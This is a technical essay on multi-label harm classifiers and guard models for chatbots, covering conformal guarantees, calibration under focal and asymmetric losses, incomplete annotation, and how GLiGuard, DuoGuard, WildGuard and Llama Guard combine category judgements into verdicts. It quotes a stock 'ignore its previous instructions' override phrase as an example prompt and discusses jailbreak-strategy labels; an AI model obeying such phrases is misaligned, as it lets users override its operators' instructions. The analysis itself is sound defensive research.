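where $h$ is the number of held-out comments with the label. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate is no higher than $E$. He set $\delta$ to 0.05. The 2,294 held-out toxic comments add 2.6 percentage points, but the first split had only 62 held-out threats, which add 15.5. Even with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the bound therefore allows the system to miss 15.5% of threats. Getting this margin down to 5 points would take about 600 held-out threats, nearly all of the 689 in the whole dataset.

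The accuracy figures in the thesis also show that the classifier's errors tend to fall on the same comments. With the larger training set, accuracy per label was between 96.7% and 99.7%, and the model got all seven labels right on 92.2% of comments. If errors on different labels were independent, it would have done so on 88%. Some of this overlap is automatic, because a mistake on "toxic" often comes with one on "non-toxic". But errors on the six harms overlap too, since the model got all six right on at least 92.2% of comments and independent errors would give 91%. The per-label figures overstate how well the classifier detects rare harms, because a classifier that never predicted a threat would also be about 99.7% accurate on threats.

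### What the separate guarantees add up to

If a conformal classifier covers each of six labels 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it covers all six at once with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. If the misses are dependent, this probability can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. The separate guarantees don't determine where in this range a system falls.

In the Wikipedia study, a comment needs coverage only for the labels it really has, so the loss is usually smaller. For a comment with two labels, the probability of covering both is between 0.80 and 0.90 if the 90% rate holds for comments of that kind. It may not hold, because the guarantee for insults averages over all insults, and insults that are also threats are too few to affect the average much.

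Örnbratt measured joint coverage, defined as the share of comments whose true labels all appear in the predicted set, and found that it closely followed the requested level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for about 90% of the comments the only true label is "non-toxic". If the system covered 95% of those comments but only half of the harmful ones, joint coverage would still be about 90%. Testing the joint guarantee would require reporting coverage for harmful comments separately.

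The "any" verdict does better because of the nesting. At a significance level of 0.1, the system labels at least 90% of toxic comments "toxic", sampling error aside. Toxic comments make up about 95% of harmful comments, so at least 85% of harmful comments get some harm label, whatever the correlations. If a policy covered unrelated harms, no single label would give such a lower bound.

The simplest method with a true joint guarantee divides the permitted error among the labels (Najjar, 2025). To keep the joint error below 10% with six labels, each label gets a significance level of 1.67%. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee holds however the labels depend on each other, but the sets are larger. With 62 held-out threats, the system can leave out "threat" only if a comment scores below every one of them. With seven labels the level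 drops to 1.43%, which is less than the smallest possible value of $q$, 1/63, so "threat" would appear in every set. Najjar calls the method unsuitable for large numbers of labels because each label's share of the error becomes too small.

The label powerset method treats every combination of labels as its own class and runs conformal prediction on these classes. It outputs a list of candidate combinations, such as "no harm", "toxic" and "toxic and insult", and the guarantee is that the list contains the true combination. The method can represent dependence between labels directly. But the number of combinations doubles with each added label, and *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* says that checking all of them takes too much computation. Örnbratt rejected the method partly because of this growth and partly because someone would still have to turn the list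 into a decision.

Six harms give only 64 combinations, so computation is not an obstacle, but the low base rate of harm is a bigger problem. Always answering "no harm" gives the right combination for about 90% of Wikipedia comments, so a 90% joint guarantee over all comments can hold even if nearly all the harmful ones are labelled wrongly. Calibrating on harmful comments alone would fix this but leave a much smaller calibration set.

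### Training losses that distort the scores

Conformal prediction needs only the ranking of the scores, but computing the chance of at least one harm requires calibrated probabilities, which some popular training losses don't produce.

Suppose a label applies to a text with probability $\eta$ and the classifier gives it a score $q$. Let $\ell_+(q)$ be the loss if the label applies and $\ell_-(q)$ the loss if it doesn't. The expected loss is

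$$C(\eta, q) = \eta\,\ell_+(q) + (1-\eta)\,\ell_-(q)$$

A loss is strictly proper if, for every $\eta$, this expression is minimized only at $q = \eta$. The standard choice, binary cross-entropy, uses $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$ and is strictly proper. Cheng and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks*, prove that two common alternatives are not.

Developers use these alternatives because most labels are absent from most items, and a huge number of easy negatives can dominate training. The asymmetric focal loss reduces their weight:

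$$\ell_+(q) = -(1-q)^{\gamma_+}\log q, \qquad \ell_-(q) = -q^{\gamma_-}\log(1-q)$$

With $\gamma_- = 4$, a harmless text that scores 0.1 contributes one ten-thousandth of its usual loss. Once the score of such a text is fairly low, lowering it further barely reduces the loss, so labels with low true probabilities get scores well above those probabilities. With $\gamma_+ = 1$ and $\gamma_- = 4$, the score that minimises expected loss is 0.30 for a label with a true probability of 1.4%, and 0.50 for one with a true probability of 22%.

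This invalidates any calculation that combines the scores. If six harms each have a probability of 1.4% and are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8%. Treating the six scores of 0.30 as probabilities gives 88%. But the ranking of texts is unaffected, so a benchmark that measures only ranking will not detect the problem.

For the focal loss, there is an exact formula that converts scores back into probabilities. The second alternative, the asymmetric or ASY loss, also ignores every negative whose score is below a margin $m$. Cheng and Vasconcelos show that no one-to-one conversion exists for it unless $m = 0$. They propose a loss that is both asymmetric and strictly proper, called SPA. On COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object labels, they obtained these results with one of their two networks:

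| Training loss | Mean average precision | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 72.2 | 8.2 |
| Focal | 74.8 | 20.1 |
| Focal, converted | unchanged | 11.1 |
| ASY | 77.5 | 30.6 |
| ASY, converted | 77.0 | 15.0 |
| SPA | 77.8 | 5.3 |
| SPA with pair term | 77.7 | 4.2 |

The ASY loss gives better rankings than cross-entropy but far worse probabilities, while SPA does well on both. The error sizes were measured on photographs and may differ for text, but the proofs are about the losses themselves, so they apply to any input.

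Cheng and Vasconcelos also tested a combined verdict by searching for images with some objects and without others, such as an apple and a fork but no knife. They ranked the images by the product of the separate probabilities. The ASY network did much worse at this than the cross-entropy network, although it was better at single labels. The gap between the ASY and SPA networks grew as the query got longer, as one would expect if errors in the separate probabilities accumulate.

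The pair term in the last row of the table trains the network to predict which of two labels applies when exactly one does. This gives the marginals more training signal, but it doesn't teach the network about dependence between labels, because the formula assumes that the labels are conditionally independent. Cheng and Vasconcelos leave losses for joint probabilities to future work.

The conformal studies of 2025 avoid the problem by setting thresholds on held-out data and leaving the scores unchanged. Örnbratt trained with cross-entropy that included weights for rare labels. If such weights apply only to positive examples, the scores are no longer probabilities. For example, a weight of 10 turns a true probability of 5% into a score of 0.34. Conformal thresholds adjust to this automatically, but they produce a set of labels with an error rate, not the probability that a particular comment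 is harmful.

### When annotators record only one label

A strictly proper loss recovers the probabilities in the annotations, which is a problem if the annotations are incomplete. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, argue that most benchmarks for harmful prompts are incompletely annotated because annotators record only the most salient harm. In one of their examples, someone who hates a neighbour wants to hurt him without getting caught. The prompt counts as hateful or violent content, physical harm and deceptive activity, but a benchmark with one label per prompt would list only one of these three categories.

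In training, a classifier learns to leave out the harms that annotators skipped, and if it correctly detects them in testing, it is marked wrong. Kou and colleagues therefore built three datasets with 15 harm categories. To save money, annotators gave each of the 88,762 training texts only one label. For the 15,063 validation and test texts, ten annotators marked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the final labels. This produced 24,034 positive labels, or 1.6 per text.

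Data with one label per text also hide the dependence between labels and can reverse it. For example, if 40 of 100 texts contain both harassment and encouragement of self-harm, 10 contain only harassment, 10 contain only encouragement of self-harm, and 40 are harmless, then the correlation between the two labels is 0.6. If annotators record only one label per text and split the 40 double cases evenly, each label appears 30 times and the two never appear together, so the correlation becomes −0.43. A model trained on these data would learn that harassment is evidence against encouragement of self-harm.

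The marginal probabilities are also too low for texts that violate several policies. If a text clearly violates three policies and annotators are equally likely to pick any of them, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives each label a score of 0.33. A developer who compares the highest score with a threshold of 0.5 then lets the harmful text through. The sum of the scores is still correct, because every harmful text has exactly one recorded label and the label probabilities therefore add up to the probability of at least one harm.

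Kou and colleagues try to fill in the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which a model infers. Their method first spreads labels between prompts with similar meanings. It then marks the highest-scoring training texts in each category as positive until the category is as common as in the fully annotated validation set. Finally, a graph network uses the co-occurrence of labels to adjust each label's classifier. They also prove that pseudo-labels lead to a lower expected error than single labels, if the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as treating every unrecorded label as absent. The experiments have to establish whether that condition holds.

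On the main dataset of prompts, mean average precision was 0.437 for the basic version, 0.463 after the first step, 0.483 after the second and 0.503 after adding the graph. The graph added 0.015 on each of the other two datasets. Co-occurrence therefore helped, but most of the gain on prompts came from repairing the labels. The full method scored 0.50 on the prompts, against 0.30 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. This comparison is hard to interpret because Kou and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's answers to yes or no, and average precision rewards finely graded scores.

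The graph's co-occurrence counts come from the validation set, where annotators marked every harm. The training set could not supply them because each of its texts has only one label. A developer with a limited budget might therefore benefit from annotating a small sample completely, even if most of the data gets one label per text.

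## GLiGuard: parallel judgements joined by fixed rules

The labels in toxic-comment data all record one kind of judgement, but a guard model for a chatbot has to make several: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs published in May 2026, makes all of these judgements at once and then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. Zaratiana and colleagues compared several versions of the rules, so we can see what the extra judgements contribute.

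GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models in the paper's comparison have 7 to 27 billion. It labels prompt safety, response safety and refusal, and checks for 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. The harm and jailbreak tasks each have an additional "benign" label for texts that fit none of the others.

### One pass, with the labels in the input

Most classifiers have a fixed output for each label. GLiGuard instead reads the labels as part of its input:

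1. The software writes the tasks and their labels in front of the text. One kind of marker opens each task, and another kind precedes each label.
2. An encoder, a language model that processes the whole input at once instead of from left to right, computes a vector for every position. Every position attends to every other, so the vector at the marker for "violence" depends on the text, on the other harm labels and on the other tasks.
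3. A small two-layer network turns the vector for each label into one number, $s_i$. It takes one label at a time.
4. For a choice between two answers, such as safe or unsafe, a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Each harm category and jailbreak strategy gets its own probability, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, and these need not add up to 1.
5. The answer for harms or strategies contains every label with a probability of at least 0.5. If there is none, it contains the single label with the highest probability.

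The labels therefore share information in step 2, but the output is still one probability per label. The training loss for the harm categories has the same form:

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] = -\log \prod_i p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}$$

The product on the right is the probability of the whole combination of labels if they are conditionally independent. The output is a set of separate scores, so it can't express conditional dependence. Through attention between labels, the vector for self-harm can depend on whether harassment is on the list, but not on the answer for harassment, because the model computes all the answers simultaneously. The model is therefore not a classifier chain.

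Because the labels share attention, they can interfere with each other. To limit this, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels at every training step, dropped each label 15% of the time and removed whole tasks 5% of the time. They leave tests with other sets of labels to future work, so it is unclear how much the scores still change with the label set. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a related family of encoders that also detect personal data. One variant stores label representations and reuses them, which only works if they do not depend on the text, so it gives up some of the exchange in step 2.

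The single pass saves a lot of time. On a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 because it generates a single word. GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7 on five sets of prompts and 82.7 on four sets of replies. The best models in the comparison reached 89.4 and 84.1.

### Outputs that contradict each other

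Suppose GLiGuard gives a prompt a probability of 0.42 for "unsafe" and 0.61 for "self-harm". With a threshold of 0.5, it labels the prompt both safe and self-harm. If every violation of the self-harm policy makes a text unsafe, the probability of "unsafe" can't be lower than that of "self-harm", so no joint distribution fits both numbers. Nothing in the network enforces this limit.

The harm output can also contradict itself. Each label has its own probability, so "benign" and "violence" can both exceed 0.5. Because of the fallback in step 5, a prompt with probabilities of 0.40 for "benign", 0.42 for "violence" and less for everything else gets the label "violence", even though that label's probability is below 0.5.

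Zaratiana and colleagues settle conflicts with overrides. Any harm category other than "benign" changes the verdict from safe to unsafe, and for prompts a jailbreak strategy can do the same. The overrides don't change the probabilities. In the self-harm example, the system blocks the prompt, but a developer who sorts prompts by safety score still finds it among the safe ones, at 0.42. No rule covers the opposite conflict, in which the safety output is "unsafe" and the harm output is "benign". The system then blocks the text without naming a harm, which is little help to a developer who wants to send self-harm cases to a crisis team.

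For replies, another rule works in the opposite direction and changes the verdict to safe if the model detects a refusal. Because this rule only removes flags, it can't fit Zaratiana and colleagues' description of their overrides as contributing to recall without reducing it. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *WildGuard* that people can confuse a refusal with a reply that first refuses and then complies. GLiGuard could realistically make the same mistake, and the rule would then declare a harmful reply safe. The published comparison of rules does not include the refusal rule.

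### Four rules for the verdict

Let $S$ be true if the safety output is "unsafe", $H$ if the harm output contains any category other than "benign", and $J$ if the jailbreak output contains any strategy other than "benign". The four rules for prompts call a prompt unsafe under these conditions:

- safety alone: $S$
- harm override: $S \lor H$
- jailbreak override: $S \lor J$
- both overrides: $S \lor H \lor J$

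A prompt might tell the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and then ask for marketing advice. If only $J$ is true for this prompt, the rules that include $J$ block it and the others let it through.

Zaratiana and colleagues applied all four rules to the same trained model and obtained the F1 scores below. The last column is the average over the three sets that contain safe prompts, calculated from their figures.

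| Rule | OpenAI moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average | Average of sets with safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| Harm override | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| Jailbreak override | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 80.7 |
| Both overrides | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 79.6 |

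GLiGuard uses the harm override by default because it has the highest average score. But the effects of the overrides vary widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. Using both overrides raises the score by 5.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and lowers it by 6.1 on OpenAI's moderation set.

An "any" rule can only add flags. When an added flag is correct, recall rises, and when it is wrong, there is one more false alarm. Whether F1 improves depends on the mix. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses, then adding $a$ correct flags and $b$ wrong ones gives

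$$F_1' = \frac{2(TP + a)}{2TP + FP + FN + a + b}$$

which is higher than the old F1 exactly when $a/(a+b) > F_1/2$. In other words, F1 goes up if the share of correct flags among the new ones is more than half the old F1. On OpenAI's set, with an F1 of 73.0, just 37% of the new flags would have had to be correct. The harm override lowered the score anyway, so most of its additional flags there were false alarms.

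By Rao and colleagues' counts, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts and the HarmBench prompt set has 239. Neither has any safe prompts, so an evaluator that flagged everything would get a perfect score on both. Without these two sets, the ranking of the four rules changes and safety alone is best. The case for the override on prompts therefore rests on benchmarks that can't show whether it wrongly flags safe prompts.

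The overrides may add many false alarms. OpenAI's set has 522 harmful and 1,158 safe prompts. If recall was 90% both with and without the overrides, the fall from 73.0 to 66.9 means false alarms rose from about 295 to about 413. If the overrides also raised recall, false alarms must have risen even more. Harmful prompts are a much smaller share of most chatbot traffic than of this set, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

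Some of the false alarms may come from labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample of errors and found that "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" had the label "safe". Others were clearly the model's errors, such as flagging the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about family gatherings as hate. They don't report the share of each kind, so readers can't correct the scores for wrong labels.

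For replies, the only two rules compared are safety alone and the harm override, because jailbreak strategies apply to prompts. Both average 82.7 F1. The override gained 2.1 points on HarmBench but lost 0.4 on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on BeaverTails and 0.7 on XSTest, a set built to catch excessive caution. Zaratiana and colleagues correctly describe this as a recall gain with no loss in average F1, but a developer whose traffic resembles any of the other three sets would get slightly worse results. One possible reason is that the full list of tasks has a single harm task for a prompt and its reply together, so a category that fits only the prompt could change the verdict on a harmless reply.

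The differences between averages are also small, and the rule was chosen using the same benchmarks as the main results. A 0.7-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the harm override would help on new data.

### Auxiliary labels from GPT-4.1

The source of GLiGuard's training labels may explain why the overrides add so little. The model learned from WildGuardTrain, which contains 86,759 prompts and prompt–reply pairs already labelled for prompt safety, response safety and refusal. Rao and colleagues relied largely on GPT-4 for these labels and had people check a sample of 500, although Zaratiana and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations. The human majority agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

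The labels for harm category and jailbreak strategy were missing, so Zaratiana and colleagues generated them with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Every safe text automatically got the label "benign". They gave GPT-4.1 each unsafe text with its safety label and asked for one of the 14 harm categories. For unsafe prompts, they also asked for one of the 11 jailbreak strategies.

In the training data, "safe" and "benign" therefore always coincide. The safety, harm and jailbreak outputs learn the same yes-or-no distinction from the same texts, and the harm and jailbreak outputs also divide the unsafe side into finer categories. If all the probabilities were correct, the harm override would never change a verdict on a prompt, because whenever "unsafe" had a probability below 0.5, "benign" would have one above 0.5 and no harm category could reach 0.5. So whenever the override changes a verdict,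 the safety output or the harm output, or both, must have a wrong probability. Flagging a prompt when either output does helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

The opposite contradiction can occur even with perfect probabilities. Suppose a prompt is unsafe with probability 0.6, and GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to label it as violence, hate or unethical conduct. Each category gets 0.2 and "benign" gets 0.4. No label reaches 0.5, so the fallback returns "benign" for a prompt that the safety output marks as unsafe.

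The jailbreak labels are particularly doubtful. WildGuardTrain includes more than 11,000 harmless prompts written with jailbreak tactics, all of which are labelled "benign". It also includes more than 10,000 harmful requests that use no such tactic, and GPT-4.1 had to assign a strategy to each of these. An output trained on these labels probably measures harmfulness at least as much as strategy.

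Each unsafe text is also labelled with only one harm category, as in the training data that Kou and colleagues criticise, so a text that clearly violates several policies can score below 0.5 for each of them. The fallback then returns one of the categories and the override blocks the text, but a developer who reads the categories learns of only one harm.

Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary tasks are only weakly supervised, and their benchmarks test the verdict, not the categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gives an idea of how hard the categories are to predict. Its 8-billion-parameter guard model for text and images chose the correct category for 76.7% of 3,900 harmful examples, compared with 73.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The most common confusions were between neighbouring categories, such as unfair and toxic content. These confusions don't affect an "any" override, since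 either category triggers it.

### DuoGuard: a verdict computed from the categories alone

A developer can avoid contradictions by leaving out a separate safety output, as in DuoGuard, a classifier whose smallest version has 0.5 billion parameters. Deng, Yang and colleagues trained it in rounds (*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, 2025). A second model generated new examples in several languages, and those that DuoGuard misclassified went into the next round.

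DuoGuard has 12 outputs, one for each of 11 harms and one for jailbreak prompts. Its loss adds up a separate cross-entropy for each category, like GLiGuard's loss for harms. A safe text is labelled with 12 zeros, so there is no "benign" label. Unlike GLiGuard's data, the training texts can have several labels. Deng and colleagues derived these from each dataset's original labels and, where those were insufficient, from three queries to Llama 3.1.

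The model card for DuoGuard recommends taking the highest of the 12 probabilities and calling the text unsafe if it exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The verdict can't contradict the categories because it is computed only from them. But, as with ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, the maximum understates risk that is spread over several categories. A separate safety output can in principle do better. It is trained directly on whether the text is unsafe, so if it is well calibrated, it gives the probability of at least one harm, however the categories depend on each other. This makes GLiGuard's safety score its most useful output for judging joint risk, though it doesn't show which harms occur together.

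DuoGuard's verdict also has a built-in equivalent of the jailbreak override, since a high score for "jailbreak prompts" is enough to classify a text as unsafe. A developer who wants to allow harmless prompts with suspicious wording has to leave that category out when taking the maximum score.

Deng and colleagues report that the smallest version has an average F1 of 74.9 on six benchmarks in English, against 63.4 for Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *DuoGuard* lists results from its own tests, which used the maximum rule and a threshold of 0.5. The false alarm rate was 2.8% on XSTest and 24.2% on OR-Bench, though both test whether a model wrongly reacts to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Because the rates differ so much between similar tests, a developer would need to measure false alarms on their own traffic. None of these figures measures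 the accuracy of each of the 12 labels.

### Whether training on several judgements helps each one

Answering all the questions in one pass is cheaper, but it could also make each answer more accurate, because what a model learns about harmful prompts may help it judge replies. Rao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with WildGuard, a guard model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. It writes three answers in a fixed order: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each question on the same data. The scores are F1:

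| Judgement and test set | One model for all three | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuardTest, adversarial | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuardTest, all | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Response harm, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Response harm, WildGuardTest, adversarial | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Response harm, WildGuardTest, all | 75.4 | 74.8 |
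| Refusal, XSTest replies | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal, WildGuardTest, adversarial | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Refusal, WildGuardTest, all | 88.6 | 87.3 |

The joint model is ahead in seven of nine rows. Rao and colleagues write that it is ahead everywhere except on refusals in XSTest, but it is also slightly behind on prompt harm in WildGuardTest. The only large difference is six points, on response harm in public benchmarks. The others are at most 1.5 points and, with a single score per model, are hard to tell from chance variation between training runs.

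The large gain may come more from the amount of data than from any relation between the judgements. More than half of the items in WildGuardTrain are prompts without a reply, so a separate response model cannot learn from them. Another ablation by Rao and colleagues supports this reading. When they removed the prompts written by human annotators, none of which has a reply, the joint model's score for response harm on public benchmarks fell from 82.4 to 76.4, the same as the separate model's score. Training on prompts apparently helps a model judge replies, which fits the explanation from multi-label research that joint training can make up for a shortage of examples.

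The comparison also doesn't separate two possible benefits, joint training and access to earlier answers. WildGuard writes its answer on response harm after its answers on the request and the refusal, so it can use them, as a classifier chain does. Part of the gain could come from this access. GLiGuard computes its answers in parallel, so it could benefit only from joint training.

No direct test of this kind seems to have followed for guard models in 2025 or 2026. GLiGuard's comparison of rules doesn't provide one, because even the "safety alone" scores come from a model trained on every task. *GLiNER Guard* reports a gain of 10.3 points in average F1 over GLiNER2 Multi, an earlier general-purpose encoder, but that measures the effect of specialising in safety. *SafeAtlas-VL* has additional outputs that imitate other guard models' verdicts, matching Llama Guard 4 on 90% of examples and GuardReasoner-VL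 on 81%. One network can evidently learn several standards at once, but these figures don't show whether learning other models' standards improves the network's own verdict. One could test this by training GLiGuard's encoder once on safety labels alone and once on all the tasks, then comparing the two safety outputs before applying any override.

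## Llama Guard: a generated list of violated categories

Meta's Llama Guard models generate their answers one token at a time, unlike GLiGuard, which computes all its answers at once. Llama Guard therefore assigns a probability to every combination of categories, but users rarely see these probabilities because the software normally returns a single finished list.

### The verdict comes first

The prompt contains a task description, a numbered list of categories, the conversation and instructions for the output. For Llama Guard 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 13 categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S13 (elections), and the 8-billion-parameter version adds a fourteenth for abuse of code interpreters. The output is still a verdict, followed by codes such as "S1,S3" if the verdict is "unsafe". Meta kept these instructions for Llama Guard 4.

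Other developers use variants of the format. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* documents a guard model that returns separate verdicts for the user's message and the reply, but only one list of categories for both. If both are unsafe, the list doesn't show which categories each one violates.

The model card in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* recommends the same score for the verdict as the original paper, the probability of "unsafe" at the first token. However, according to *Tutorial*, a user's guide on Hugging Face, the first token that Llama Guard 3 generates is always whitespace, so the software has to read the probability at the second token.

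Codes appear only after "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can't be lower than the probability of any code. This rules out the contradictions that can occur between GLiGuard's separate outputs. If it is well calibrated, the probability of "unsafe" is the chance of at least one harm, as with GLiGuard's safety score.

Whether the model learns anything about categories that occur together depends on its training data. For the original Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues had 13,997 prompts and the same number of replies annotated. In both sets, the counts for the six harm categories and "safe" add up to exactly 13,997, so each text apparently had at most one harm category. The training data would then have contained no lists with two codes. Later versions use different categories and so must have different labels, but the published model cards don't state how many of their training texts have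 more than one category.

Inan and colleagues also describe a single-category mode, with one category per prompt as in ShieldGemma. To prepare the model for category lists that vary between prompts, they sometimes removed the violated category from a training prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". All their results for individual categories come from the single-category mode, so those results don't measure how accurate the generated lists are.

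### From one list to a probability for each code

Suppose a text might violate S1 (violent crimes), S3 (sex crimes) or both. The model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7. After "unsafe", the first code is S1 with probability 0.6 or S3 with probability 0.4. If S1 comes first, S3 follows with probability 0.45, and if S3 comes first, S1 follows with probability 0.2. Otherwise the list ends. Multiplying along each path, as in a classifier chain, gives the probability of every possible answer:

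| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.231 |
| unsafe, S1, S3 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.189 |
| unsafe, S3 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.224 |
| unsafe, S3, S1 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.056 |

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, produces "unsafe" and S1. This is also the most likely of the four lists. It suggests that S3 doesn't apply, but the model gives the two categories almost the same probability. Answers containing S1 have a total probability of 0.231 + 0.189 + 0.056 = 0.476, and answers containing S3 have a total of 0.189 + 0.224 + 0.056 = 0.469.

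The order of the codes makes the list even less representative. "Both categories" has a probability of 0.245, higher than "only S1" or "only S3", but this is split between two lists, one for each order. The most probable complete answer is "safe", at 0.300, because the other 0.700 is spread over four lists. A decoder that searched for the most probable complete answer would label the text as safe, even though the model assigns a 70% probability to its being unsafe.

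Praharaj and Kasundra define three scores for a code $C$. Let $X$ be the prompt and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer. The conditional probability is the probability of the code at the step where the model writes it:

$$P(t_j = C \mid X, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

The joint probability is the product of the probabilities of all tokens up to and including the code:

$$P(t_1 \mid X) \times P(t_2 \mid X, t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_j \mid X, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

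The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all complete answers that contain the code:

$$P(C \mid X) = \sum_{T \text{ contains } C} P(T \mid X)$$

For S1 in the example, these are 0.6, 0.42 and 0.476. Their "joint probability" refers to the beginning of one answer, not to a combination of labels. The first two scores exist only for codes in the written list, so S3 gets neither. The conditional probability can mislead even for written codes. Llama Guard splits a code into two tokens, such as "S" and "3", and Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the last one. If S3 is the only category that could plausibly follow S1, the "3" is almost certain once the model has written a comma and an "S", even though the chance that it continues the list is only 0.45.

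The marginal probability is expensive to compute exactly. Thirteen categories have 8,192 combinations but about 17 billion possible lists, because each combination can appear in many orders. Praharaj and Kasundra approximate the sum with a search that follows only likely paths:

1. Start from the prompt and compute the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability of, for example, 0.99.
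3. Add each of these tokens to the answer in turn and multiply the path's probability by the token's.
4. Whenever the answer now ends in a code, add the path's probability to that code's total.
5. Repeat from the new answer until the model ends it, the answer reaches a maximum length or the path's probability falls below one in ten million.

The published pseudocode also abandons the remaining branches at a step if the token that ends the answer has a probability above 0.7, which can distort the result. In the example, the list ends after S3 with probability 0.8. If the search tries tokens from most to least likely, it never finds the answer "S3, S1", so the total for S1 is 0.420 instead of 0.476 and S3 looks more likely than S1.

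A developer could also get the joint risk from the same search. Adding the probabilities of the two lists that contain both codes gives 0.245, slightly more than the 0.223 that independence would imply. Praharaj and Kasundra compute only one score per code, not the joint risk. As with parallel scores, the highest marginal understates the overall risk, since both codes are below 0.5 even though the text has a 70% chance of being unsafe.

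### What the recovered scores improve

Praharaj and Kasundra tested the scores on 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and replies with harm labels. They used two versions of Llama Guard and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model not trained specially for moderation. Besides F1, they report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a text with a given label scores higher than a text without it, which is 0.5 for random scores.

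| Model and data | F1, written list | F1, marginal | AUROC, conditional | AUROC, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, synthetic | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 3, synthetic | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.934 |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
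| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

The marginal scores are better in every row. For Llama Guard, the conditional and joint probabilities leave F1 almost unchanged from the written list, which makes sense because they don't add any codes. The AUROC gains are much larger than the F1 gains, probably because the marginal score also ranks codes the model didn't write, while the other methods have no information about them.

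The synthetic data favour the method. Praharaj and Kasundra had language models write each text so that it violated at least two or three categories. If a model tends to end its lists too early, any method that adds codes will score well on such texts. The dataset has no safe texts, so the score doesn't reflect false alarms on them. Praharaj and Kasundra then had three language models label the texts and kept only those where at least two of the models agreed with the intended labels, which probably removed many ambiguous cases. On BeaverTails, the F1 gain for Llama Guard 3 is 0.031, less than half the 0.067 on synthetic texts.

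Praharaj and Kasundra also don't explain how they chose the threshold that turns a marginal score into a label. If they tuned it on the test data, the reported F1 gains are too high. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the improvement in ranking is more reliable.

Praharaj and Kasundra do not report calibration error. When Llama Guard 3 gives S1 a marginal probability of 0.476, their experiments don't show whether 48% of such texts violate S1. A developer therefore can't yet put the scores into the formulas for combined risk. The search also takes many more steps than generating a single answer, and they warn that this may make it too slow for real-time use.

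### One label at a time

The first step already gives a probability for every code, such as 0.6 for S1 and 0.4 for S3 in the example. If these probabilities indicate which labels the model will eventually write, searching through many lists might be unnecessary. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined whether they do in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*. They gave several Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters ten worked examples each and recorded the label probabilities at every step. The data included SemEval (tweets with up to 11 emotions), GoEmotions (comments with 27 emotions, which they merged into seven), a set of Reddit comments about six moral values, and a puzzle about objects in boxes.

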